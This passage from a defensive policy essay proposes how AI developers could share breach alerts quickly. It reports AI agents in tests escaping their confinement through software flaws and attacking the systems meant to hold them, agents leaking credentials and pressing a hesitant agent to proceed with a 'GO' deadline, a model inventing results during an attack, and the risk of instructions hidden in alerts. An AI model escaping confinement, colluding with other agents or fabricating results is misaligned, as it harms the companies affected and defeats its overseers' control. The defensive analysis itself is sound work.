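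The same weeks also show how a warning can fail by being too narrow. OpenAI repaired the flaw that the agents had used in June and told JFrog, the software's maker, on 6 July. Two days later the agents were on the internet again by a different route. A warning that described only the first flaw would have left another client just as exposed. The client would have had a reason to cut the connection altogether if the warning had said that agents stuck on a hard task were attacking the systems meant to confine them.

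An alert can also fail because the developer detects the breach too late. If a faulty test setup let an agent out every three weeks and the developer took 54 days to detect the first breach, as OpenAI may have in Australia, two more would happen before anyone could send a warning. If detection took eight days, as with Hugging Face, a warning could prevent both. Developers found several agent incidents only when they went back through months of old records, too late for a warning to stop those breaches.

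On balance, the warning is worth sending because a client can check a test's network settings in an hour. Whether it would have prevented a particular breach in Irregular's tests depends on whether somebody had noticed an earlier breach with the same cause in time. Developers could improve the odds by changing their contracts to require the tester to tell every client within an hour that an agent has reached an outside system, describing the setup without naming the client concerned.

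### Weeks for a weapon, minutes for a password

How quickly an alert must arrive depends on the danger. Someone who uses a model to help with a biological weapon still has to get materials and equipment and make experiments work. If the project takes six weeks, a day of careful human review uses about 2% of that time. The review is worth the delay because the alert names a person as a suspect, and a student may ask many of the same questions as a plotter. The recipients are also people: police officers, health officials and staff at companies that make DNA to order.

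The hard part in such a case is t(detect), because each question can look harmless and the person may spread them over several weeks and several companies. Developers might detect the misuse sooner if they had an agreed way to ask each other, within the limits of privacy law, whether they have concerns about the same account details. A faster connection between them won't help with detection.

Automated attacks leave less time, but people are not always too slow to interrupt them. Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 actions by the agents, spread over four and a half days, or roughly 160 an hour. The agents would have completed about 200 actions on average in the 75 minutes that a contact point might need to answer a call and check it. But the attack took days, and a person could have interrupted it at many points. In the GTG-1002 campaign, too, each target took hours.

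Individual steps were much faster. By 5:04 a.m. on 11 July, 26 minutes after the first secrets leaked, the agents had posted Hugging Face's credentials where all the other agents could read them. GTG-1002 sent several requests per second at its peak. If hundreds of agents will have a password within half an hour, an alert that somebody has to read before acting is too slow to get it cancelled in time.

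### Alerts between machines

For those steps, one company's software can send indicators straight to another's. Security teams already have a standard format for this, called STIX, in which an indicator can include a confidence score, an expiry date and a mark showing that the sender has withdrawn it. Similarly, GitHub, which hosts software code, scans public code for exposed keys and notifies the company that issued each key, and that company can cancel it automatically.

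Exposed credentials suit this treatment well. The recipient can check that the key is one of its own, so it doesn't need to trust the sender, and the owner of a wrongly cancelled key can get a new one in minutes. If software had reported the 14 users' credentials to Hugging Face and Hugging Face had cancelled them automatically, neither company would have needed to know that an attack was coming. File fingerprints are nearly as safe, since a legitimate file will almost never match one by accident.

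Network addresses and account patterns are more dangerous to act on. Many people can share one address, so blocking a wrong one can shut out many innocent customers. If a shared feed contains 10,000 addresses, 0.5% of them are wrong, and 200 innocent customers use each of those 50, then 10,000 people lose access. These customers can switch to a competitor if only one developer blocks them, but if six developers block automatically from the same feed, all six turn them away at once, and none may know why.

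The Hugging Face attack shows that correct indicators can easily lead to the wrong people being blocked. The agents used an application belonging to one of Modal's customers, someone else's account at another company, and ordinary public web tools. An accurate list of addresses involved in the attack would have included all of these. Software that blocked everything on the list would have cut off two further victims, the normal users of the web tools, and OpenAI, which was a paying customer.

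Errors can also gain credibility as they spread. If one company sends a mistaken indicator and two others pass it on, a fourth may mistake these for three independent reports. Each indicator should therefore keep the identity of its original sender, even if only the hub can see the name, so that recipients can count original sources rather than copies. An attacker who understands the system could exploit the same weakness by routing an attack through a hospital's network so that other organisations block the hospital.

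AI can shorten t(verify) a great deal, but it also adds a new source of mistakes. Hugging Face used AI to work through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of the usual days. Claude, however, invented results during the GTG-1002 campaign, and a model that writes alerts could invent an address in the same way. Before an alert goes out, ordinary software should check that every address and fingerprint in it occurs in the logs.

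An attacker could also mislead the recipient's AI system by hiding instructions in an alert that it reads. During the Hugging Face attack, according to OpenAI, one agent hesitated because its next step looked unauthorised, and another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. Agents did not consistently distrust goals from other agents. A machine-readable alert should therefore have fixed fields for addresses, times and requested actions, and leave any free text for people to read.

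The automatic response should also be mild. Software can slow an account down, ask its owner for another proof of identity, or hold a new server for an hour, and each of these measures should lapse unless a person extends it. The exception is a developer's own test, which the developer can let its software stop immediately if a signed alert reports that an agent may have escaped. Stopping a test by mistake wastes some computing time and a few hours of a researcher's work, but it doesn't harm customers.
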